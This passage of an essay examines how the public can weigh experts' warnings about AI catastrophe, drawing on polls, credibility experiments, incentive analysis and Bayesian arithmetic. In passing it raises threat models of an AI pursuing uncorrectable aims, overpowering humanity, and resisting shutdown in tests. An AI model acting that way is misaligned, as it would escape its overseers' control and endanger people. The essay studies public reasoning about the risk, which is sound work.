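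The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this case for the wider literature in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They concluded that the evidence fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but differ over which sources are credible. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, Kahan accepts that motivated reasoning can look like this. He answers that in motivated reasoning, the wish to fit in with a group determines both people's earlier beliefs and how they treat new evidence, so they only appear to be judging the evidence by those beliefs.

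### Testing credentials against agreement

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) report the newest test of Kahan's idea in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*. They first asked 208 Americans which attributes matter when deciding whether someone is an expert. Respondents put personal experience, intelligence and moral character near the top, followed by education and a relevant degree, and put party politics low.

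In one study, 498 people read short biographies of fictional experts on six topics, from skincare to police brutality, without learning the experts' views. Long study of the topic raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. Weaker signs of knowledge mattered much less, with an Ivy League degree adding 0.11 and a large public following 0.09. People's judgments were mostly sensible, with a few odd exceptions. On stock investments, for example, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics.

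In the third experiment, 1,776 people who were for or against abortion rights read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. He, or in half the versions she, was either a medical graduate with a long research career or a mechanical engineer who had taken up the subject three years earlier. The biography also gave the author's view on abortion or left it out. These are some of the average trust ratings, from 1 to 7:

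| Author | View on abortion | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Same as the participant's | 5.05 |
| Medical graduate | Not given | 4.92 |
| Medical graduate | Opposite to the participant's | 4.01 |
| Engineer | Not given | 3.98 |

Readers found an engineer who agreed with them as credible as a doctor whose opinions they didn't know, and clearly more credible than a doctor who disagreed. Agreement accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and qualifications for about 7.5%. Qualifications still increased trust, whatever the author's opinion. Readers on both sides of the abortion debate were about equally biased toward authors who agreed with them.

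The charitable reading also applies to much of this, but one result is hard to reconcile with it. Participants rated the author's academic background as more relevant to abortion when the author shared their view, even though the relevance of an engineering degree doesn't depend on its holder's opinions. This effect was much smaller than the effect on trust, and the researchers compare it to the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone influences judgments of their particular qualities.

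Abortion is close to a worst case for expert influence, since most participants had already made up their minds. Güngör and colleagues think expertise might prevail over existing opinions on subjects with less history. People with strong values can also still listen to experts. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), a reply to Kahan, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his co-authors point out that Kahan's theory predicted that telling the public about scientific consensus would only push the sides further apart. They note that this prediction has largely failed.

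### AI risk acquires a political side

How much of this carries over to AI depends partly on whether views about AI catastrophe become a marker of political identity, and there are signs that they are starting to. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race (YouGov, 2023). According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

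Other polls found a gap in the same direction, but of a different size. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI, of any kind, very serious. However, the research group Clearer Thinking found in American data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, measured across 16 worries. The divide may be recent, or it may appear only on certain questions.

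On September 13, 2026, five days after Coxon resigned, President Trump attacked people who wanted companies to slow down, as The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) reports. By the 15th he had called fears of extinction a "hoax", according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026). The change among liberals is measured from 2023, so his remarks can't explain most of it, but they may affect what happens next. An American who hears that Hubinger fears extinction can now guess which party would like the message, and anyone who judges experts as Güngör's participants did will let that guess influence how qualified Hubinger seems. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI researchers.

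### A prize on both sides and a question without a discipline

Ignoring politics and considering only qualifications would greatly help laypeople judge most scientific disputes, but it would help less with this one because some of the most highly qualified experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has long dismissed the idea. Since all three hold the same award, it is no reason to prefer one man's forecast to another's.

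YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, the figure was 43%. Most of them have probably never built an AI model, so this is weak evidence about what specialists think, but it does suggest that laypeople can't use a person's work in tech as a hint about which way an informed person would lean.

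The deeper trouble is that no established discipline studies AI catastrophe as such, in the way that climatologists study the climate. The nearest thing is AI safety research, but a forecast of catastrophe needs a good deal more. It combines at least three kinds of skill:

- Building AI systems teaches people what the systems can do now, how they fail, and how quickly they are improving.
- Forecasting is the skill of turning incomplete evidence into probabilities that match how often things happen. Whether specialists or general forecasters do it better is something to settle from their records.
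- Studying risk means knowing how accidents spread through complicated systems and how governments, companies and the public react to danger. Safety engineers, epidemiologists and political scientists do this work, mostly on other subjects.

Few people have all three. Even within AI, Field's survey showed that machine-learning and safety researchers tend to know less about each other's subjects. Coxon's three years in pretraining qualify him to talk about how the models are made and how his employers behaved, but give him no particular knowledge of whether an army or a health service could cope with an AI that had turned against people.

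Knowing one part of the question very well may do little to answer the whole. Suppose catastrophe requires that companies build AI far more capable than people, that this AI pursues aims people can't correct, and that it then succeeds in killing or permanently overpowering everyone. To use invented numbers, a layperson might give the first a probability between 40% and 100%, the second between 5% and 50% if the first happens, and the third between 10% and 50% if the second does. Multiplying the lowest figures and then the highest gives a range from 0.2% to 25%. If an engineer then established that the first probability is exactly 80%, the range would be 0.4% to 20%, which is nearly as uncertain as before.

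Her opinion still has some value. If the layperson's main reason for doubt was that such AI would never exist, her evidence addresses that doubt. She may also have thought hard about the other two steps, but her authority covers only the first, so she has to give reasons for the others.

### Epistemic trespassing

In a 2019 paper in the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, a co-author of Güngör's study, used the term *epistemic trespassing* for experts passing judgement outside the area in which they are competent. The standard example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. The prize can mislead novices because it is real evidence of exceptional ability, and only someone who knows both fields can see that this ability doesn't extend to the claim.

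In *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (2020), the philosophers Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu apply a similar thought to people who tried to settle disputes among epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that laypeople, including experts in other fields, usually grasp only the big picture and lack the specialised knowledge the dispute depends on. They add that people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, so they feel competent when they trespass on another field.

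On this view, many of the most vocal commentators on AI catastrophe are trespassers. Hinton trespasses when he moves from neural networks to the fate of civilisation, and so does a sceptical computer scientist who assures the public that governments would step in before the danger got out of control. Güngör and colleagues suspect that trespassers can even have an advantage over legitimate experts, since they are free to say what an audience wants to hear.

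One could reply that calling someone a trespasser makes sense only when other people have the expertise to judge the question, and new questions have no such experts. Pauling ignored cancer specialists who had the evidence and methods to test his claim, but nobody holds the corresponding position on AI catastrophe. If everyone who speaks about it is a trespasser, the label doesn't distinguish one speaker from another. A rule that only experts on the question may speak would leave nobody to debate it, or only people who had declared themselves the experts. Ballantyne himself recognises that many questions need evidence and techniques from more than one field.

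The reply is right about the question as a whole, but different parts of the question call for different experts. The people who run and study shutdown tests know best whether a particular model resists being switched off in them. Biologists and epidemiologists are the experts on whether a released pathogen could kill everyone, and an AI researcher who makes claims about it without consulting them is trespassing just as Pauling was. People who study governments are the experts on how likely governments are to cooperate on a pause. So the charge works best against single claims, since Hinton will be an expert on some of the claims he makes in an interview and not on others.

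It also matters how a trespasser supports a claim. An engineer who writes that she relied on two named virologists for the step about pathogens gives the reader something to follow up, unlike one who offers the same conclusion on the strength of her own fame. A trespasser can also spot a mistake that insiders have stopped noticing, but a layperson will rarely be able to tell such a case from Pauling's without hearing how the insiders respond.

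### Turning the conclusion round

Kahan's experiment suggests that anyone impressed by a credential can check their own judgment by asking whether they would accept it if its holder said the opposite.

A reader who finds Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics a strong reason to worry can test this by imagining that he had called the danger negligible. If the reader would then dismiss the prize as irrelevant, because physics has nothing to do with the behaviour of governments, it is also irrelevant to his actual warning. The same test applies to a reader who finds LeCun's Turing Award reassuring. That reader doesn't need to imagine the opposite case, since Hinton and Bengio hold the same award and are worried.

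The check also works on missing credentials. A worried reader might dismiss Ball's scepticism because he has never built an AI system, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, has no university degree. Readers who hold a missing qualification against one of them can ask whether they would hold it against the other. Similarly, if running AI, car and rocket companies makes Elon Musk's warning worth hearing, it also makes his predictions of abundance worth hearing.

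It is easier to judge credentials fairly before knowing what each expert believes. Güngör's participants weighed degrees and experience sensibly as long as the biographies left out the experts' opinions. A reader can recreate those conditions by writing down what training or experience would be relevant to a claim before looking up who holds which view.

The check shouldn't demand equal treatment. As the arithmetic about the climate author showed, a reader can reasonably trust an author somewhat less for reaching a surprising conclusion, provided that she also becomes somewhat less sure of her own view. But it is suspicious if she treats a credential as decisive for one conclusion and worthless for another. Neither Kahan nor Güngör tested whether asking the question makes people judge better, and someone determined to keep a belief can always invent a reason why this case is different. A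 reader who honestly answers "no" should ignore the credential on both sides and look for a better reason to believe either expert.

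## Judging employers, money and motives

Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award but disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, so their credentials can't settle which of them to believe. Many people then look at who pays an expert and what the expert stands to gain. Such a stake can be a good reason to discount a statement, but nearly everyone who speaks about AI has one, so treating every stake as disqualifying would rule out almost all of them.

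### Whom people trust on AI safety

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults on whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted were university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody. Unfamiliarity explains some of this distrust, since 35% of people who had never used AI trusted nobody. But so did 30% of those most worried about AI's long-term effects, and 26% of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do. The lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers.

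Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents would most trust researchers or international bodies. The institute campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, and in the report's conclusion it accuses many AI companies of hampering safeguards. It is also a non-profit, one of the groups that came out well in the survey. An outside firm did the interviewing, and the figures may well be right. But respondents read during the survey that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have influenced their later answers.

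Trusting someone's advice about AI is different from trusting them to run it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey from spring 2025 in which 2,000 Americans chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the organisations listed, partnerships between several countries, or between government and business, were chosen more often than private firms or the US government alone.

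People also judge AI scientists more harshly than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which Americans rated scientists on 13 points from 1 to 5. These are five of the averages, with higher figures more favourable:

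| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unintended consequences, on which AI scientists scored worst. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.5% of 2,519 adults expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. But the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59) than for unintended consequences (0.52), and only 0.26 for competence. Americans seem fairly willing to accept that AI scientists are competent, but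 doubt their honesty and goodwill, the parts of trustworthiness that a motive would affect.

Political ideology mattered much less for ratings of AI scientists than for ratings of other scientists. In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general that year, and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The last of these surveys took place in February 2025, well before President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. The surveys also asked about AI scientists as a group, so they can't show whether people would trust Hubinger more than Abbass.

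### Honest fear or marketing

The poll that Public First carried out for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned also asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought these leaders genuinely believe it, 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important, and the rest chose neither. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports these figures and also that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, including 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue.

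The poll doesn't quite support the conclusion in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) that the public largely believes what AI leaders say. Someone can believe that Dario Amodei is really frightened and still think that he is wrong, or that he is the wrong person to be in charge, as the 74% of Americans with little or no trust in AI leaders may well do. The two explanations for such warnings are also compatible, since a chief executive could give a sincere warning and be pleased with what it does for the company's reputation.

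The 63% doesn't show that the September warnings raised concern, because earlier polls, like YouGov's from October 2025, used different questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 63% includes people who called the risk moderate, which need not mean likely. Counting only the answers "almost certain" and "significant" gives 37%, a rise of 10 points in under four months instead of 36. The two polls also sampled different populations, registered voters in one and all adults in the other.

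Measuring a change in opinion requires asking similar samples the same question on two dates. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round after September would show whether opinion had changed since the summer, but not which speaker had changed it.

### Speaking against interest

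People usually find a statement more convincing when the speaker would be worse off if listeners believed it, which psychologists call *speaking against interest*. A confession usually convinces people more than an alibi, for example, because few people confess to something that will harm them unless it is true. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this effect with a convicted criminal and a prosecutor, each of whom argued either for more powerful courts or for weaker ones. The criminal had little success when he argued for weaker courts. When he argued for tougher law enforcement, he was very persuasive and about as effective as the prosecutor, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

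In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener might suspect in a speaker. With *knowledge bias*, the speaker's background has given him a lopsided picture that he honestly believes. With *reporting bias*, he knows better but tells his audience what suits him. In their experiment, people read a speech about a conflict between business and the environment after learning something about the speaker or his audience that led them to expect a certain position. When the speaker took the opposite position, readers thought him less biased and agreed with him more.

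Later studies have found the effect less dependable. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), participants read about a scientist who said he valued either public health or economic growth and then concluded that BPA, a chemical used in some plastics, was or was not harmful. In the first experiment, a conclusion that matched the scientist's values lowered trust in three of four groups, while a conclusion that went against them lowered it in only one. The researchers described the support for the idea as moderate in this experiment and weak in a second.

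*Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Münster on how carefully people check what they hear. It used tables that most people misread. In one example, 98 people recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't. More people recover on drug A, but the recovery rate is 67% for A and 75% for B. Earlier studies found that only 30% to 40% of people get such tables right, which is worse than guessing. In the experiment, a man commented on a table about chocolate milk and memory during a debate about banning the drink from school canteens. He was a university scientist, a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, and he argued either for or against the drink. In every version, he was wrong about the table.

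Readers interpreted the table better when the lobbyist defended his company's product than when he argued against it. The direction of the argument made no such difference for the scientist or the insurer's spokesman. Once participants realised that the table contradicted the man, they trusted him less in every role, but they thought he had meant to deceive them only when he was the lobbyist. So suspicion made people check the figures, and a lobbyist who argued against his own product seems to have escaped some of that scrutiny, although his claim was just as false. Similarly, when an AI company warns about AI, the surprise that impresses listeners may also stop them from examining the argument.

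No experiment seems to have given randomly chosen people the same warning about AI catastrophe from different speakers. Field varied the text that AI experts read, and Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of claims about energy. The closest study of laypeople and catastrophe is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Of the attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% had raised their estimate and none had lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts had lowered theirs and none had raised it.

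The event clearly moved newcomers, but everyone there heard the same speakers, so the study can't show how much the speakers' identity mattered. The audience had also chosen to come, and Nate Soares is a co-author of both the study and the book. A proper test would need several speakers, each giving a warning to some groups and a reassurance to others, as in the chocolate milk experiment. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether listeners reacted to the speaker or to the surprise of hearing that speaker take that side.

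### Five speakers and their incentives

It is harder to tell whether a warning about AI goes against the speaker's interest than whether a criminal's call for tougher courts does. The table lists what five kinds of speaker might gain or lose if the public believed them.

| Speaker | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of an AI company who warns | An image of powerful products; rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow; a truce in an expensive race | Customers and investors; freedom from regulation; public goodwill |
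| Researcher who resigns and warns | Attention; perhaps a new career as a writer or campaigner | A high salary; shares not yet handed over; future jobs in the industry |
| Employee with shares who warns | The same image of powerful products; a larger budget, if the employee works on safety | The value of the shares, if buyers or regulators take fright; good relations with managers |
| Campaigner who warns | Donations, influence and standing in the movement | Better-paid work elsewhere; reputation, if the warning looks foolish in ten years |
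| Sceptic with a rival research programme who reassures | Money and students for the rival approach; fewer rules for all research | The chance to sell the rival approach as the safer one; reputation, if things go badly |

The chief executive's position is the most complicated. In September, according to Landymore, Amodei published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. A joint slowdown would reduce these companies' revenue, but it would also spare each of them the cost of keeping up with the others, and strict enough terms could keep newcomers out. An outsider can't tell from the essay alone which of these considerations mattered most, or whether any did.

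Eagly's distinction helps in judging a researcher who resigns. Someone who gives up a salary to say something is probably not saying it for the money, so a resignation is good evidence against reporting bias, but not against knowledge bias. Coxon spent three years among people who thought constantly about superintelligence, and if that gave him a distorted picture, he still had it when he left. Resigning also doesn't remove every interest. A former employee who keeps his shares loses money if his warning ruins the company, which makes the warning more impressive, while one with a book to sell gains from alarm.

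An employee's shares can make a warning more or less credible. If Hubinger holds stock in Anthropic, his statement that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence could plausibly lower the stock's value, though a cynic could answer that investors hear only that Anthropic expects to build something enormously powerful. It is better to ask how a particular statement is likely to affect the share price than whether the speaker owns shares. The effect of saying that AI might kill everyone is ambiguous, but much less so if the speaker adds that their own employer is unprepared for that danger.

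Listeners expect campaigners to persuade, and this is a difficulty even for scientists who don't campaign. In an experiment reported in *Controversy matters* (2017), the public thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them when he only gave information, and thought so more strongly when he argued for a solution. How listeners judge a personal commitment depends a good deal on their own opinions. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 621 people about researchers with a personal stake in their subject, either veganism or LGBTQ issues. Participants favourable to the subject found such researchers more trustworthy, and those unfavourable to it found them less so. If that carries over to AI, worried listeners will take a campaigner's lifelong concern as dedication, and sceptical listeners will take it as bias.

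LeCun, a sceptic, has long argued that today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, and he works on a rival approach. His reassurance about language models benefits that approach, just as a safety researcher's alarm benefits safety research. Scholars who study the present harms of AI also compete with work on extinction risk for attention and grants. People seldom raise these interests, perhaps because they aren't tied to a company's name. Van Antwerpen and colleagues, however, counted a rival theory as a vested interest alongside money.

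### How much a motive should lower the weight of a warning

Every speaker has some motive, so the useful question is how much that motive should reduce the effect of what they say. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that the risk from AI is high by her own standard. The 2% is her confidence in that claim, not her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Her odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

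A chief executive then warns the public. The listener thinks there is a 60% chance that someone in his position would do this if the risk were high and a 10% chance if it were low, because warnings frighten customers. The warning is therefore six times as likely if the risk is high. This multiplies her odds of 1 to 49 by six, giving 6 to 49, or a 10.9% probability that the risk is high.

Then she reads that fear is good publicity. She still thinks there is a 60% chance he would warn if the risk were high, but she now thinks there is a 40% chance he would warn even if it were low. The likelihood ratio falls to 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 49, a probability of 3.0%. Her estimate is nearly eight percentage points lower only because she changed her opinion of how often he would give the same warning when the risk was low.

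Neither 60% nor 40% comes from data, but the numbers make the suspicion easier to test. Someone who thinks the ratio should be 1.5 has to believe that two in five executives with fairly harmless products would tell the public those products might kill everyone. One could check that against other industries, such as cars or medicines, where companies don't usually advertise that way, although the power of their products is rarely such a selling point.

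If the warning is pure marketing, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener should stay at 2% rather than go lower. If the 26% who told Public First that the warnings are marketing are right, they have a reason to ignore the warnings but no reason to think AI is safe. The warning would be evidence of safety only if executives whose products are harmless gave it more often than executives whose products are dangerous. That could be true, since companies have been known to hide real dangers, but it needs a separate argument.

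The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who offers reassurance. If he is six times as likely to make his statement when the risk is low as when it is high, the listener's odds fall from 1:49 to 1:294, a probability of about 0.3%. If he would usually say it anyway because his research programme depends on it, and the ratio is only 1.5, her probability falls to about 1.3%. Someone who divides the weight of the executive's warning by four because of his motives, but gives the sceptic's reassurance full weight, needs a reason to think that the sceptic's motives are weaker.

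### Who gets to speak

Employers also influence which statements listeners hear. Staff at AI companies often have legal duties of confidentiality and depend on their managers for pay and promotion, so an employee with alarming information may say nothing. Listeners could wrongly take that silence as good news.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated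 with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't establish which account is right. Companies do have to protect secrets, and an employee fired for mishandling them would have a strong motive to call it punishment for candour, just as OpenAI would have a strong motive to cite policy if it had fired someone for speaking up. How much the public learns in future depends less on the true reason than on what the remaining staff believe. If they believe the three researchers' account, those with doubts will be more careful about voicing them, even if the account is mistaken.

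When employers restrict speech, a listener should read less into silence but has no reason to read less into a warning. Suppose, as in the earlier numbers, that an employee who is free to speak would warn the public with a probability of 60% if the risk were high and 10% if it were low. The probabilities of silence are then 40% and 90%, a ratio of 0.44, so his silence should lower the listener's probability that the risk is high from 2% to 0.9%. If the employer stops nine warnings in ten, justified or not, silence has a probability of 94% if the risk is high and 99% if it is low, and the listener should stay at about 1.9%. A warning that does get out is still six times as likely if the risk is high, because the employer has cut both chances by the same factor.

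Restrictions on what employees can say vary in strictness and in which views they discourage. While leading alignment research at Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, so it evidently tolerates some uncomfortable remarks. Recruitment can tilt opinion towards concern, because a company that attracts people who worry about AI will have worried staff whatever the facts are. Marks observed that senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more concerned. This could be because people grow more worried as they learn more, or because the less worried ones leave or don't rise. A listener can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what the same people thought when they joined.

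University researchers have no share price to protect, but they have reputations. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the posts of 97,737 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans invented academic profiles with different political posts and asked how credible each scientist was. These are the losses compared with a politically neutral scientist:

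| Political posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 gave much the same results. Party loyalty explains a good part of the pattern, since Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones lower, while Republicans tended to prefer moderately Republican scientists. In a further experiment, economists who shared research on a politically charged subject lost credibility with readers on the other side, even though no party was mentioned.

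The experiment's five topics did not include AI, and nobody seems to have repeated it with AI researchers. If fear of extinction becomes a mark of the American left, a computer scientist who posts about it may lose conservative readers just by raising the subject. That would be a poor reason to stop listening, because a researcher's views on immigration have hardly any bearing on whether AI could escape control. Those views should affect the weight of her warning only if she would have given it regardless of the evidence, to help her side.

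The fear of losing credibility also keeps some researchers quiet. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a bigger penalty than the experiment had found. Many hesitated to share political opinions online, and they saw less harm in speaking about their own field than about other subjects. Few people can be sure that the whole question of AI catastrophe is in their field, so cautious researchers may leave it to colleagues who don't mind the penalty or whose followers reward them for speaking.

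## Reading how sure an expert sounds

Researchers who speak publicly about AI catastrophe differ in how sure they sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hubinger, who is also alarmed, put the chance at more than 10%. Abbass rejects percentages but assures the public that the situation is controllable. Listeners who can't assess the arguments can still hear these differences, and may be tempted to assume that the surest speaker is the best informed.

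### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call this rule of thumb the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. The students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to go up. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, so the stocks he put at 70% rose about 70% of the time. The other made more extreme judgements than his results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

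Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release on an early version of the research, reports that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although the advisers were right about equally many of the 24 stocks they assessed. The students also thought that he knew more. In the last of the published experiments, his confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed he had made.

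The heuristic has some basis, because people who know a subject well often do sound surer than people who don't, although the connection can be weak. A confident tone is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have sounded less sure if he were wrong. If a pundit sounds certain about everything, his certainty about any particular claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence either way. The financial advisers' audience had no good reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, because the two men's results were equally good.

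### When a mistake comes to light

Confidence can backfire once listeners catch the speaker in an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this with invented court cases. Jarrett (2007) describes the work for the British Psychological Society in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. When the witness made no visible mistake, students found the testimony more credible if the witness was absolutely sure than if they admitted some doubt. In the two versions where the witness said a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he had, students found the sure witness less credible than the unsure one. A prosecution witness who got the time wrong after admitting doubt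 was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Their position was closer to that of someone listening to Russell and Abbass. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported two more experiments with opposing witnesses in 2008. They concluded that credibility depends on whether witnesses were justified in their beliefs, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains it.

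All of this depends on the audience finding out about the mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when the audience doesn't find out. They first asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Better guesses gave participants a better chance of a $100 prize. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The adviser gave a ten-pound range for each person's weight and said how sure he was. Some advisers were 95% sure on average, and others 30%.

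For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and the participants learned the true weight after each guess. An adviser who really was right 95% of the time would miss five in a row only about three times in ten million. Participants rated the advisers' credibility from 1 to 5 at the end:

| Adviser | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
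| Very sure | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unsure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

When advisers sounded sure, accurate ones scored a third of a point higher and inaccurate ones scored lower by nearly twice as much. Sounding sure did not reliably change how far participants moved their own guesses towards the adviser's, which depended mainly on his accuracy.

Sah and her colleagues then repeated the task with 377 people in three groups. One group learned after every photograph whether the adviser had been right, one never did, and one could find out by giving up a lottery ticket each time. The figures below show how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means they ignored him and 1 means they adopted his number.

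| Feedback on the adviser | Very sure adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, the difference in persuasiveness between the confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, the confident adviser was much more persuasive, and accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. When feedback cost a ticket, only 35% of the people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser, even though a confident adviser's mistakes would have been more revealing.

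Guessing weights for a lottery ticket is very different from judging the fate of humanity, and most of the participants were students. But the conditions without feedback resemble the AI dispute. A listener can't find out whether Soares is right about superintelligence, and few people will take the time to look up what he and his critics said about other matters.

### Admitting uncertainty

Some researchers have argued that admitting doubt can make experts more persuasive. In 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported three experiments on consumer advice, including a restaurant recommendation, in which experts persuaded people more when they expressed some uncertainty, while non-experts persuaded people more when they expressed certainty. They argued that the mismatch between speaker and tone made people more interested.

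A later team repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people and did not reproduce the result. Certainty made the expert more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, although the estimate is imprecise (0.03 to 0.52). It made the non-expert more persuasive by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The finding that experts persuade people better by hedging is therefore doubtful.

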